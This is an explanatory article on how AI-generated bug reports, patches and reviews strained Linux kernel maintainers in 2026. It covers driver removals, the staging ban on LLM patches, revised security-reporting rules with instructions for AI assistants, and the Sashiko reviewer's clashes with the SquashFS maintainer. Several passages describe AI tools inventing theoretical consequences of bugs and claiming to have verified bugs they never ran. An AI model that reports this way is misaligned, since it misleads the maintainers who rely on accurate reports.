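An attacker would have needed a machine with the driver loaded and permission to open its device files, which rules out the attack on nearly every Linux system. But on a factory computer where a control program uses the VME bus without administrator rights, the flaw would give that program access to kernel memory. The value of the reports therefore depended almost entirely on whether such computers still existed and ran current kernels.

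Some of the work had nothing to do with security. In May somebody sent a patch that only broke up lines longer than 80 characters, and Kroah-Hartman's patch-bot, a program that replies to patches with common mistakes, responded. In July, Nguyen (2026), in *[PATCH] staging*, proposed a fix for a small memory leak in the Tsi148 driver.

### From the first removal attempt to Linux 7.4-rc5

Gabriel Ramos Barbosa Mota had already proposed deleting the whole driver on 12 June, calling the code obsolete and unmaintained. Kroah-Hartman asked, "Are you sure there are no current users?" He also told Mota to test-build changes before sending them. An automatic test had found a problem with the patch, and Mota (2026), in *[PATCH] staging* followed up by removing a leftover reference to the deleted directory. On 15 June the same developer, signing as Ramos (2026), in *[PATCH] staging*, sent a new version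 without a description, and the patch-bot sent back a request to explain why the patch was needed. The driver stayed, and the question about current users was still open.

A new removal patch reached the mailing list on 21 October. This time Kroah-Hartman accepted it the same day, according to Rudra (2026), in *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel Because AI Kept on Finding*. The patch spent about a month in his staging tree and was also in linux-next, which combines changes waiting for Torvalds so that developers can test them together. Nobody reported a problem. Kroah-Hartman sent the pull request on 27 November, Torvalds merged it within hours, and Linux 7.4-rc5 came out on 29 November without the driver. In his announcement, Torvalds named the removal and some changes to ext4 file system tests as the two things that made this release candidate look unusual.

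The patch deleted 8,931 lines across 16 files and added none. Mota's June version would have removed 8,584 lines, and most of the difference is a 297-line documentation page that Mota had left in place. The patch removed the shared VME code as well as the driver, so anyone whose private VME board driver relied on that code lost it too, even if they had never used vme_user.

### What the public record supports

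Kroah-Hartman gave two reasons in the pull request, the lack of users and the constant search for bugs with language models, and Torvalds kept both in his merge message. The October patch doesn't mention AI. Its author called the drivers orphaned and wrote that Kroah-Hartman wanted them removed instead of patched further. Rudra points out that neither document shows what the models had flagged, so readers can't judge from them how many of the reports were accurate. The documents also don't give the number of reports, so readers can't work out how much time the deletion will save.

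The public patches fill only a little of this gap. They show that vme_user had at least one serious memory error, and that somebody working with Claude sent a fix for it. It is unclear from Kiguchi's credit line whether Claude found the flaw, wrote the patch or only helped with the description. Some of the reports Kroah-Hartman complained about probably described the same missing check, because people using several different methods found it so readily. The summary above Rudra's article calls the reports "useless", which may well be right in the sense that fixing the bugs would have helped nobody, but that doesn't mean the bugs were imaginary.

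### Moxa and the network drivers

Kroah-Hartman had much better evidence for a similar removal in the summer. On 3 August he proposed deleting a driver for the Moxa Intellio, a card that adds serial ports to a computer. The driver had been in the kernel since 1999, and his patch removed 2,148 lines. He wrote that language models were "starting to poke at it" and would find "interesting" things that wasted everyone's time. According to It's FOSS's *Nobody Touched This Linux Driver for Years, Until AI Started Poking Around* (2026), Moxa had stopped making the hardware in 2017 and told a kernel developer in 2021 that it had no plans to continue the product line. In May 2026 a Moxa employee, Crescent Hsieh, confirmed that software support had also ended and offered to help write the removal patch.

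AI affected the timing of that removal more than the decision. Moxa was also still working with the kernel developers, and at the end of July Kroah-Hartman was discussing Hsieh's patches for its newer boards, so the developers had someone to ask about the old ones. In the public account of vme_user, by contrast, no manufacturer confirmed that its customers had moved on.

The largest group of removals came in April and was mostly networking code. LWN's *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports* listed proposals to drop old Ethernet drivers, the amateur radio protocols, and the ATM and ISDN systems for carrying data over telephone networks. In the amateur radio patch, developers wrote that the code had long attracted bugs and reports from syzbot, an automatic fuzzing service. AI-generated reports had added to that burden and nobody had stepped up to help, so the developers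 wanted the code moved out of the kernel "to protect our sanity".

The proposal to remove Ethernet drivers shows how easily developers can be wrong about users. Lunn (2026), in *[PATCH net 00/18] Remove a number of ISA and PCMCIA Ethernet drivers*, proposed deleting 27,646 lines, mostly for hardware from the last century. Lunn wrote that these drivers had caused little trouble until "newbies using AI and fuzzers" began finding issues in them. He thought it unlikely that anyone still used the hardware, but put each removal in its own patch so that a volunteer could restore a driver.

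Just over an hour later, Byron Stanoszek replied that he used one of the drivers, for 3Com network cards, on several hundred industrial PCs, which he updated to the latest kernel about once a year. Lunn suggested staying on version 6.18, which should receive updates until December 2028. Stanoszek said this approach had failed before because when a PC breaks down, the customer buys a new main board and moves the old cards over, and the new board's graphics need a newer kernel. Lunn took the driver off the list on 22 April, the day after he proposed deleting it.

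Stanoszek's objection succeeded because he read about the plan in time. Kicinski wanted the deletions sent to Torvalds by that Thursday, two days after Lunn posted them. Torvalds merged the removal of ISDN and various old network drivers that day, according to Slashdot's *Linux Drops ISDN Subsystem and Other Old Network Drivers*. An owner of several hundred machines who missed the plan would have found out about the removal a year later, during an upgrade.

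Other developers questioned whether deletion was necessary. John Paul Adrian Glaubitz, a Debian developer, recommended ignoring the reports. He expected reporters to lose interest once they noticed that maintainers didn't address every issue, and he doubted that anyone would connect such old hardware directly to the internet. Finn Thain argued that it made little sense to remove a driver over issues "only noticed by AI and not by actual users". Daniel Palmer half-jokingly proposed labeling code that "only crazy people use" and letting maintainers ignore untested AI-generated patches for it.

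Lunn's reply to Stanoszek best answers these suggestions. The networking maintainers expected many more AI-generated fixes from people who could not tell a good one from a bad one. Maintainers would rather spend their time on drivers from the last ten years, so patches for older ones would get less review and some bad ones would be accepted. The 3Com driver had needed only two fixes since 2016. A stream of plausible patches could make it less stable and hurt its few users. Ignoring every patch would avoid this but leave real flaws in place, and each new reporter would still have to discover that nobody was answering. Kicinski rejected Palmer's label as a poor use of maintainers' time. He preferred that hobbyists keep old drivers outside the kernel, as modules that users load separately.

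### The rule against AI-generated patches in staging

Minutes after posting the Moxa patch, Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject staging patches generated by language models. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux, Greg Kroah-Hartman Draws a Line* (2026) reported that he was responding to an "onslaught" of them. His main reason was that newcomers can learn how kernel development works by doing staging's many simple clean-ups. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026) quoted him as writing that anyone who used a model for these clean-ups was "EXPLICITLY defeating the whole purpose" of the area.

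In July, for example, a newcomer sent a series of 61 patches for a wireless driver in staging, then admitted using a language model for ideas, some of the descriptions and part of the code. Kroah-Hartman replied that the first patch was obviously wrong, that the kernel's rules required the sender to disclose such help, and that people should learn to do the work themselves first. He has used an AI-assisted fuzzer to find kernel bugs himself, and isn't opposed to AI in general.

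The one exception to the rule is that a person may submit a fix for a security bug found by a language model if they have tested the fix on the hardware the driver controls and describe how they tested it. Someone asked gregkh what would discourage people from trying until they caught him off guard. He answered that it is very obvious when a beginner has used a model. That is probably true of careless patches, but he can't know how many careful ones he has missed.

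Hardly anyone owns VME hardware, so requiring hardware tests came close to banning AI-assisted patches for vme_user. Alhouseen had no VME hardware and Tautschnig used the fake bridge, but neither said that he had used AI, so the rule might not have applied to them. The rule also covers only patches, not reports. Someone with a chatbot and no VME hardware could still e-mail the security team about a hole in the driver, but could no longer send an acceptable fix. This protects maintainers from bad patches but leaves them more of the repair work. Deleting the driver may have started to look like the easiest solution, and the October patch arrived eleven weeks after the rule.

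### Fewer reports against unseen users

Unlike Donaldson's proposal to close unverified reports, deleting a driver works on every kind of report, including verified duplicates and true reports about bugs that hardly matter, and nobody has to read them first. It also removes flaws that nobody has found yet, but only from new kernel versions. Machines that stay on an older kernel keep the driver and any bugs it still has. Lunn wondered in April whether people would start running their AI tools on older kernels, in which case some of the reports would continue.

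Deleting the driver hurts users the developers don't know about. *Zu hoher Wartungsaufwand* (Gerke) describes vme_user in its headline as a driver for industrial and military hardware. Operators of such equipment often keep it for decades, and some would be reluctant to discuss it on a public mailing list. Few of them are likely to test linux-next, so a month there without complaints mainly shows that the removal didn't break anything for kernel developers.

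Developers have deleted staging drivers by mistake before. In *Merge tag 'staging-5.7-rc1'*, Torvalds recorded the return of the Octeon drivers after people turned out to be using them. *Merge tag 'staging-6.7-rc1'* mentions that one user of the Ethernet driver qlge appeared after its removal, and that developers were working out how to restore it. These cases show that a mistaken deletion is fairly easy to reverse, because the old code stays in the kernel's history. Finding a maintainer is harder. Stanoszek had several hundred machines that depended on the 3Com driver, but he still declined to maintain it.

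If anyone still needed the vme_user driver, the timing of its removal made the mistake worse. At the start of the year, LWN expected version 7.4 to be the next long-term kernel, which cautious industrial users tend to choose because it receives updates for years. If Kroah-Hartman had waited for the next merge window, 7.4 would have included the driver, and any remaining users would have had several more years to notice the plan and object. The reports would also have continued for those years, at least from people who examined that version.

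Deleting the driver was probably right, because there is little reason to keep patching a driver with a long-standing memory error, no active maintainer and no known users. The case is weaker than the one for removing the Moxa driver, though, and it is still only Kroah-Hartman's belief that nobody uses the deleted driver. Few other maintainers can do the same, because the driver's 8,931 lines were about 0.02% of the kernel, while almost every Linux machine needs the networking code that receives the most reports.

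## The kernel's rules for bugs found with AI

Deleting code works only where nobody needs it, so for the rest of the kernel the developers have tried to get better reports, mainly by rewriting *Security bugs*, the documentation page on how to report a vulnerability. Willy Tarreau revised the page in three main rounds in 2026. In April he handed some of the security team's clerical work to reporters, in May he set conditions for using AI, and in November he turned the accumulated advice into a procedure.

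### April: finding the right maintainer

On 3 April Tarreau sent Kroah-Hartman three patches for the page. In one, he estimated that 80% of the security team's work was working out which part of the kernel a report was about, looking up its maintainers with a script, forwarding the report and replying to the sender. Any reporter can do this, and in the new text he gave them the exact commands and told them to write to the maintainers themselves, with a copy to the security team. He also assured them that picking the wrong maintainer would do no great harm, because the developers trust all official maintainers.

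"Begging reporters for patch proposals" also took a good deal of effort. Tarreau wrote that most reporters were willing to send a patch but hadn't known it would help. He therefore added the list of four things every report must contain, along with the suggestions about the bug's location and a possible fix. He also asked for a separate message for each issue, and removed a promise that the team would "develop and release a fix", since its members mostly help other developers write one.

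The April patches don't mention AI, but the flood of reports evidently prompted them. Tarreau told Kroah-Hartman that they covered the difficulties of that week and that he wanted them online quickly so the team could send people with incomplete reports to the page. He hoped the team would no longer have to look up maintainers for 90% of reports. Kroah-Hartman accepted the patches within five hours, and they first appeared in Linux 7.0-rc7.

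These changes help an honest reporter who has a real bug but doesn't know the customs. They help less against false reports, because a language model can supply a version number and a list of maintainers for a bug that doesn't exist.

### May: which bugs count as security bugs

Most of the reports were real by this time, so the developers needed a way to turn away the ones that didn't matter for security. On 26 April Tarreau posted a first attempt at defining a security bug, based largely on a proposal by another kernel developer, Leon Romanovsky. In the second version, Tarreau moved the threat model into a separate document, as Kroah-Hartman had suggested.

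A flaw counts as a security bug only if it breaks one of the kernel's guarantees, such as the separation between users or between the memory of different programs. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* lists what the developers exclude, including obsolete kernel versions, features meant for debugging, and code in staging. The vme_user driver was in staging, so from May onwards its memory error was officially an ordinary bug. Six months later Kroah-Hartman was still complaining about people who searched the driver with language models. Some of them may have followed the rule and reported their findings as ordinary bugs, but those reports would still have taken up his time.

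Other exclusions cover attacks that are possible only in a laboratory. Tarreau ruled out attacks that need billions of attempts, and bugs that appear only when a fake USB device poses as another one. He also ruled out attacks that take far more effort than they are worth, such as building a complete keyboard emulator to recover seven bytes of leftover memory. Exclusions like these can save a maintainer hours on a report that is technically correct, but they can also mislead reporters. A reporter who had to wait 14 hours for NoisyTCP to work might have mistaken it for an excluded brute-force attack.

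Shuah Khan, who reviewed the draft, mostly asked for clearer or kinder wording. Tarreau had blamed misdirected reports on "ignorance or misunderstanding" of the threat model. Khan suggested "lack of understanding", and Tarreau explained that he had meant people who didn't know the new document existed. The page now refers to "a lack of awareness". Khan also found a rule about isolated user environments hard to follow, and Tarreau agreed to remove a double negative.

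Askar Safin raised more serious problems in June, in a reply to Tarreau. The threat model promises users a fair share of the machine's resources, so a literal reader could treat an unfair scheduler as a security bug to be reported privately. It also describes protection against processor flaws as a best effort, so someone who found another flaw like Meltdown, which exposed protected memory in 2018, might conclude that they should announce it openly. Safin assumed that Tarreau meant neither. These ambiguities matter more than they would in an ordinary manual because the developers ask people to give the text to language models.

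### The conditions for AI-assisted reports

Another of the May patches dealt with AI directly. Tarreau observed that reports usually met the team's standards when the sender had verified both the bug and the fix. Most of his conditions require other people to do what those senders did.

The first rule is that reporters must start with a clear summary and keep the rest short. AI-generated reports tend to have many sections and far too much detail, which makes it hard to find the affected file, the version and the impact. The team sometimes told people to trim a report and send it again because it was too long to read.

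Reports must also be in plain text. Chatbots often format their answers in Markdown, which marks headings and bold type with hashes and asterisks that get in the way when developers forward a report or quote it in a reply. Tarreau had already discouraged Markdown in a November 2025 patch, partly because it leads people to open confidential reports in online viewers. A reviewer of that patch said Markdown was perfectly readable and the rule should mention PDF and ZIP files instead. Tarreau kept the rule, and the November 2026 version also bans PDFs and archives.

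The condition about impact reduces triage work more. Under it, reporters should state only what they can verify, for example that any user can gain permission to change the machine's network settings. Many AI-generated reports instead "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences", and a maintainer has to consider each one before rejecting it. A maintainer can test the claim about network settings in a few minutes, but can't test a page about what an attacker might do afterwards.

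Donaldson would probably care most about the reproducer. AI tools can often write one, so the reporter must ask for it and test it thoroughly. If it fails, or the tool can't produce one, the reporter should seriously doubt that the bug is real. This rule is milder than the page's general rule about bugs that nobody can reproduce, and it makes more allowance for flaws like NoisyTCP.

Reporters must also have the tool propose a fix, and they must test that too. Tarreau's reason is that many AI tools write code better than they evaluate it. If nobody can test the fix because testing requires rare hardware or a network protocol that hardly anyone uses, the bug probably doesn't threaten anyone's security.

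A tested patch can still be dangerous. In April, on a public mailing list about open source security, Lucas Holt urged people who publish a bug to have their AI write a patch as well, rather than leave the work to somebody else. Brian May (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that simple patches that look good can hide serious security problems. His example was a change that Debian, a version of Linux, made to the encryption library OpenSSL in 2006. The change silenced warnings from a testing tool, but it also removed nearly all the randomness from the encryption keys the library generated, and Debian didn't announce the problem until 2008. The software kept working in the meantime, so an ordinary test would have passed. A maintainer still has to understand an AI-written fix, even if it saves some typing and shows where the problem is.

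Finally, Tarreau asked reporters to show restraint with code that hardly anyone uses. If nobody has changed a file for more than a year and only one person maintains it, it probably has almost no users to protect, and the reporter needn't take up the maintainer's time. This test is rough, because developers seldom changed the 3Com network driver either, and it still had users.

### Instructions for AI assistants

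By September the page also contained instructions for AI tools. Reporters should have their assistant first read the page and the threat model. The assistant should then work on an up-to-date copy of the main kernel source, note the exact version, and verify that the bug is real. It should also identify the maintainers and write a fix that compiles without warnings and passes the kernel's style checker.

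After that, according to the Linux kernel documentation, the assistant "MUST" prepare a plain-text report with the four required items. At the top, it must add a temporary section with the recipients of the patch, the recipients of the report, and a reminder for the reporter to check their e-mail program's settings. The reporter removes this section before sending the report.

These instructions rely on the team's observation in the spring that reporters' AI tools mostly followed its documentation. Tarreau wrote on 6 May that the tools seemed "pretty good at swallowing our doc updates". A person who would never read a page of rules may therefore still send a short, correctly addressed report. This helps less if the bug doesn't exist. An assistant can follow every formatting instruction and still say it has verified a bug when it has never run the kernel, and a tidy false report may take longer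 to dismiss than a messy one.

The September text was also confusing because some of its instructions conflicted. According to one paragraph, reporters should withhold the reproducer because the report would go to a public list. According to the instructions for assistants, a little further down, the report should go only to maintainers, and only the patch should go to the list. The page also told everyone who had used AI to treat the bug as public, then immediately advised anyone in doubt to report it privately.

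The rules an assistant reads also depend on which copy of the kernel it has. In May, Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable kernels, considered copying one of Tarreau's changes to version 7.0. According to an AI-written analysis attached to the proposal, several older branches, from 5.15 to 6.19, didn't even have the April text. (Levin warned above the analysis that it "may be completely bogus", but this part came from a simple search of the code's history.) An assistant working on one of those branches at the time would have read an older page that lacked the instruction to switch to up-to-date source code.

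### The November procedure

Torvalds merged another 14 patches on 29 November, just before he released Linux 7.4-rc5. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the largest patch only reordered paragraphs and the others each changed one paragraph. The rewrite was overdue, because Tarreau had complained on 12 May, the day the documentation maintainer accepted the previous changes, that several sections dealt with the choice between public and private reporting. Six months of small additions had made this worse.

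A newcomer must now send only one report at first, with a copy to the security team, and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape. If they send more before then, they may get no reply. A person with an AI tool can produce twenty reports in an afternoon with the same mistake in all of them. Under this rule, developers have to explain the mistake only once. The rule doesn't limit how many newcomers can each send a first report.

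The developers expect reporters to answer their questions within seven days and will most likely drop a report if the answers take longer. The page had long warned that they might abandon reports from people who didn't respond promptly, but it hadn't set a deadline. If the developers don't answer for a week, the reporter can send the report again, mark it as a repeat and copy the security team.

A reporter who used AI sends the fix and the report separately. The fix goes to a public mailing list with a description of the problem that leaves out how anyone could exploit it. The reporter sends the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a reference to the public patch so that they can match the two. This is safer than the May text, which let a reporter announce an AI-found bug publicly without offering a fix.

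Imagine a driver for a USB desk lamp that lets ordinary users choose how fast the lamp blinks. The driver divides by the number they enter and doesn't check for zero. A student, Nadia, gives the code to a chatbot, which points out that entering zero could crash the kernel.

Nadia owns the lamp, so she can test this. If she had to imitate the lamp in software, the threat model would exclude the bug. She installs the current kernel on an old laptop, and when she enters zero from an ordinary account, the laptop freezes. If changing the setting required administrator rights, this would be an ordinary bug and she could report it on the public list. She changes the driver to reject zero, checks that the laptop no longer freezes, and looks up the maintainer.

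Nadia posts her patch to the public list with a note that the driver must not accept a blink rate of zero. She then writes privately to the maintainer in plain text, giving the exact kernel version, the conditions, the three-line script that causes the crash, and a reference to her patch. She copies the security team on this message because it is her first report and because only one maintainer is receiving it. The chatbot has also pointed out suspicious code in two other drivers, but she has to keep that for later.

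On Tuesday the maintainer asks whether an older model of the lamp has the same problem, and Nadia has until the following Tuesday to answer. In the meantime, automatic tests and an automated reviewer called Sashiko check the public patch. A second student who has found the same bug can see that a fix exists and doesn't need to write to anyone. Once somebody confirms that Nadia's report was in order, she can send the other two.

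The procedure works well here, but the patch reveals more than Nadia's careful description does. Anyone who sees that the driver now rejects zero knows to type zero on a machine without the update.

### Whether secrecy would protect anyone

Torvalds suggested the public rule on 6 May, after a week of clearing his inbox. He argued that a bug somebody finds with fairly standard AI tools is not a secret, and that secrecy is the only reason to have a private list. Tarreau agreed, but thought this was only "99.9% true". He had found bugs with such tools himself and knew that much depended on luck and how a person guided the tool, so someone who had worked hard might be the only one to know about a bug. He wanted an exception for such people, but most reporters believed they had done something exceptional.

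Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, suggested in reply to Tarreau that only people who had built a full exploit should use the private list. Everyone else would report publicly, with a reproducer for the crash if they had one. The third version, which Tarreau posted on 9 May, contained neither exception. Anyone who had used AI to find a bug had to treat it as public, even if they had good reason to think that nobody else knew about it, and had to leave the reproducer out of the public report.

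The developers' main evidence was the daily duplicates, and on 8 May Tarreau added that some bugs had been reported three times. He had also asked a language model running on his own computer to look for one type of bug throughout the networking code. Without any hint, it found a bug that someone else had recently published.

This shows that many of these bugs are easy to find more than once. The page makes the stronger claim that bugs found with AI "systematically" turn up with several researchers, often on the same day. But even by Robinson's estimate, duplicates were less than a third of the reports, so most bugs on the list had only one known finder. Attackers don't report what they find, so an unknown number of other people may have found these bugs too.

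Kroah-Hartman also argued that AI companies feed their models' output back into later models, which makes that output "totally public". This argument is less convincing, because a new model takes months to train, many providers promise business customers not to train on their data, and a bug somewhere in the training data is much less visible than one on a public mailing list.

Joshua Peisach made the main objection during the same discussion. He wrote that anyone can in theory find a bug in open source code, but few people may know about it until somebody announces it. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since the kernel contains a finite number of bugs. Tarreau answered that a bug found by one language model was very likely to be found again, and that criminals might have been using it for weeks or months. Keeping exploits private would still slow unskilled attackers,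 who in his view do the most damage. He added that the developers update the page regularly and could change the rule if circumstances changed.

Peisach's objection is strong because attackers have AI tools too. If a language model can find a bug somewhere in the networking code, it should easily identify one from a patch that shows the exact lines. A cautious description hides a patch's purpose from a casual reader, but probably not from someone who has a model examine every patch on the list.

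Users also have to wait for the fix to reach their version of Linux. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, changed to a two-week cycle for stable updates in September because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs, Canonical Changes to a Two-Week Stable* (2026). A routine fix that just misses one update could presumably wait another two weeks.

An embargo doesn't remove this delay, but it can give companies like Canonical time to prepare, so that users get the update at about the same time as attackers see the patch. The developers' best reply is that a fix written in private rarely reaches that point without problems. It doesn't go through the automatic tests and wider review until someone posts it to a public list. If those reveal a mistake, everyone has to wait for a corrected version, and anyone else who knew about the bug has had an extra week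 to exploit it.

Whether secrecy is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how serious the bug is. Nobody would organise a coordinated update for Nadia's lamp, so an embargo would only delay the fix. An embargo would make more sense for the multipath TCP flaw, which let Anthropic take over servers remotely, because companies have good reason to test and prepare a fix in advance. But Goodtech's *Linux 7.4* explains that the public rule applies even to AI-found bugs that fall within the threat model. The reviewers discussed exceptions for unusual effort and for full exploits, but an exception for the worst flaws would have been easier to justify.

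Even so, the rule is sensible for the great majority of reports, which describe ordinary bugs. The accidental postings that Slashdot reported in October revealed flaws that had no fix yet, whereas under the November procedure the first thing the public sees is a patch.

### Ignoring reports without blocking people

The kernel's rules give maintainers some quick ways to recognise the unverified reports that Donaldson wants them to close. A maintainer can see immediately that a report has no exact version number, arrived as a PDF, or is one of ten a newcomer sent at once. The maintainer can also ask a question about the bug, which a reporter with a working reproducer can answer by running it again. A reporter who has only a chatbot's description may not reply within seven days, or could ask the chatbot to invent an answer, which the maintainer would then have to check.

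The rules are also gentler than Donaldson's proposal in that they contain no procedure for blocking anyone and, as Pogorelec notes, still encourage people who are in doubt to report privately. Beginners will therefore sometimes believe a chatbot and send the kind of report that Donaldson wants closed. Tolerating such reports is probably the right choice when most reports are real.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptography code for the programming language Go, takes a view closer to Donaldson's. He argues that maintainers can ban a person who sends slop (bad reports), because someone with a better AI set-up will soon report the same vulnerability properly. Like the kernel's public rule, this assumes that other people will find nearly every AI-found bug within days. If most bugs have only one honest finder, a ban could leave a real vulnerability open until an attacker finds it. Juho Forsén,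 who has reported many security bugs in Go, instead wants maintainers to rely more on researchers they trust. The kernel's one-report rule is a modest step in that direction, because a newcomer has to send one good report before the developers accept more.

These rules depend on people, or their AI tools, reading the page. In May Tarreau wrote that AI-based reports "consume the doc" and that this would make them less painful for maintainers. But he also compared the flow of reports to a shower under Niagara Falls, and he wrote this before most of the AI rules were merged. The security team hasn't published figures showing whether reports improved afterwards, and the November procedure is less than a week old.

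In November, Tarreau still thought a fair number of reports came from people who had never read the page. He suspected they had found the security team's address in the networking documentation or the guide to submitting patches, so he removed it from both. That should send more people to the rules first, but it won't help when a chatbot gives out the address from an older copy of the documentation.

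## Maintainers who cut back or came close to resigning

Phillip Lougher and Lorenzo Stoakes, two experienced developers, complained about AI in November 2026. Lougher came close to resigning as a maintainer, and Stoakes stopped reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. They were struggling with patches and comments on patches, whereas the kernel's reporting rules apply to people who send in bugs. Their cases are the best evidence so far of whether Donaldson's prediction that good developers will quit is coming true in the kernel.

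### Lougher's patches for SquashFS

Lougher created SquashFS, a file system that packs files into a compressed, read-only image. Router makers use it to fit a whole system into a small memory chip, and many Linux installation discs use it too. On 23 November he posted the third version of a set of 23 patches prompted by a recent wave of AI-generated reports. In his covering note, quoted in *Squashfs* (Lougher, 2026), he wrote that only four of the patches directly fixed problems reported by AI. He had found the other problems himself by reading and testing the code.

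Many of them were serious enough to fix. The old code sometimes used numbers it read from the disk without checking them, or stored them in variables that were too small. Thirteen of the patches came with reproducers. Lougher wrote that in some cases someone could tamper with a SquashFS image so that ordinary users could read files they shouldn't. Three patches dealt with memory use. On very large file systems, the old code could request up to 64 MiB, while the new code needs at most four pages, which is 16 KiB on most machines.

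The AI reports did some good by getting Lougher, who knew the code best, to read it again. But he wrote that the patches were meant "to shut up woefully stupid AI" that everyone had had to put up with for the previous couple of months.

By then the outsiders' reports were only part of Lougher's trouble. He had added five of the 23 patches since the first version, three of them in response to Sashiko, the automated reviewer. Two fixed problems that Sashiko had found in his earlier patches. The third was meant to keep it from "getting stuck in logical contradictions" when later patches added more checks, so he was now changing kernel code partly to suit a reviewing tool.

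### How Sashiko works

Sashiko uses a language model to review kernel patches. Gushchin (2026) announced it on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, after he and his colleagues at Google had worked on it for several months. It reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists. At launch it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, and Google paid for the computing. "Agentic" means that the model works through a review in several steps instead of giving a single answer, as a simple chatbot would.

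Sashiko automatically reviews patches that developers post to the list and publishes the model's comments on a public website. If a developer posts a corrected version, Sashiko reviews that too, and may comment on code that it passed the first time.

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs, which he identified by the "Fixes:" line that kernel developers use to name the earlier change that caused a bug. Sashiko found 53% of them, according to LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system*. Gushchin pointed out that human reviewers had missed every one, though a bug could get into this sample only if they had missed it. The result shows that Sashiko can catch many mistakes that people let through, but it doesn't show how many wrong or trivial comments a developer has to read for each real bug, which was Lougher's complaint.

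The project had reason to want such help. Two days after the announcement, Jonathan Corbet wrote in LWN that kernel developers had often invested too little in their tools and sometimes seemed determined to do things the hard way. Torvalds also supports using AI in code review. In July, during an argument over Sashiko, he rebuked developers who opposed it and told them that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). A maintainer who would rather not have AI reviews probably can't expect much support from him.

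### Warnings from AI and objections from a human

Lougher's angriest message was about the size of a variable. A 32-bit variable can hold whole numbers up to about 4.3 billion. Code might use one to store the size of a block, even though the file format limits blocks to 8,192 bytes. An AI reviewer that misses this limit treats the size as if it could be anything up to 4.3 billion and warns of an overflow, which happens when a sum is too large for the variable and wraps around to a small number.

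To stop these warnings, Lougher used 16-bit variables, which can hold values only up to 65,535. Two such numbers add up to at most 131,070, far too little to overflow a 32-bit calculation. He described using the smaller variable as a way to tell the AI that the value couldn't be any larger.

David Laight, another kernel developer, objected less than six hours after Lougher posted the patches. He called 16-bit sizes "a recipe for disaster". The programming language C does arithmetic on 16-bit variables in 32 bits, then cuts the result down to 16 bits to store it. If the code adds one to 65,535, it gets 65,536 but stores zero. Laight also disliked using variables that could be negative for values that never are. He wanted unsigned 32-bit variables, which Lougher expected would bring the AI warnings back.

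Laight was right about the code, though he rudely called the patches he had looked at "horrid beyond belief". A 16-bit variable throws away whatever doesn't fit instead of enforcing the format's limit, and it may hide a mistake from the AI reviewer without removing it. It is usually better to use a 32-bit variable and explicitly reject any size above the limit.

Lougher's patches did add such checks. According to OpenNET's *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026), he had added one on block sizes because Sashiko required it, and a review with another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, then criticized it. Lougher wrote to Laight that submitting patches to the kernel had "become impossible", because the workarounds he needed for AI reviewers drew complaints from humans, leading to an endless cycle of changes.

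A long series of patches can easily get stuck in this way. Suppose, as an invented error rate, that a model wrongly flags one patch in ten. A series of 23 patches then has only a 9% chance of passing without a wrong objection. If the series must also pass review by a second model that makes just as many mistakes, but different ones, the chance falls below 1%. An author can answer a wrong objection without changing any code, but answering still takes time.

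Adding models can also reduce the number of wrong comments, if someone compares the results before the author sees them. Kicinski, the networking maintainer, wrote in August that Meta had provided enough money and access to run several leading models on each patch, and that this eliminated some hallucinations. At the invented error rate, if the author received only the objections that two models shared, about one series in five would get a wrong one. But this would also discard real bugs that only one model found.

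### Morton's review with Claude Fable

Andrew Morton ran the review with Claude Fable. Morton is one of the kernel's most senior developers and collects patches for many parts of it, including SquashFS, before they go to Torvalds. On 23 November he sent Lougher the model's comments. One described a real bug in the function squashfs_lookup(), where the kernel could try to use a null pointer, which doesn't point to valid memory. This can crash a system, but the bug could occur only with debugging output switched on, so few users would have encountered it. Morton wrote a fix and told Lougher that most of the other comments were optional.

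Lougher replied that he was worn out by AI's ability to find fault with everything. He argued that the models made matters worse because they didn't understand the context. One comment concerned his refusal to accept images with extra padding between certain tables. Lougher answered that the format had prohibited such padding since he created it in 2002. A model reading the code may well get a rule like this wrong, even though the format's creator knows it without looking it up.

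He ended by asking Morton to stop handling SquashFS changes. He accused Morton of harassing him for the previous four weeks and said he was almost ready to give up as maintainer, but wouldn't, because then Morton would have won.

OpenNET presents the harassment as Lougher's own assessment, and the messages it describes from Morton seem mild. Morton is also partly responsible for the code he passes on to Torvalds, and an extra review that finds a real bug is a reasonable use of his time. But it's hard for a developer to ignore "optional" comments from the person who decides whether his patches move forward. Morton needed little time to generate the list, while Lougher had to think about every point on it. Donaldson complains of the same imbalance between strangers and maintainers, but Lougher and Morton were both longtime maintainers, and Morton was trying to help.

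Lougher posted a new version on 25 November. He called it an interim version, meant only to check whether Sashiko still reported problems. Once it reported none, he planned to address the comments from other AI systems, although those changes might cause Sashiko to report problems again.

Morton agreed that it was awkward for developers to have to post patches on a public list just to get a review from Sashiko. Each new version of Lougher's series sent about two dozen more e-mails to people like Laight, who then spent time on code that Lougher might be about to change. Private reviews are limited because the service costs Google a lot to run and people might abuse it. Morton suggested allowing them for developers who already have a certain number of changes in the kernel, but this hasn't happened so far. Private reviews would have spared Lougher some of the public arguments, but not the contradictions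 between models.

In the meantime Morton, whom Lougher had asked to leave SquashFS alone, put the new version into one of his own test branches and into linux-next. As of 30 November, Lougher had not resigned, and his fixes were moving towards the kernel.

### Stoakes and the memory-management patches

Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, had cut back two weeks earlier. He has contributed to the kernel since 2014 and wrote a book about how it manages memory. On 10 November he sent four patches that removed his name from several lists of reviewers. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux : un vétéran jette l'éponge* reports that he gave up reviewing the code that frees memory when a system runs short, the core of memory management, the related code in the Rust programming language, and a section for everything else. He also handed Zi Yan the work on transparent huge pages, a feature that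 lets the kernel manage memory in larger blocks.

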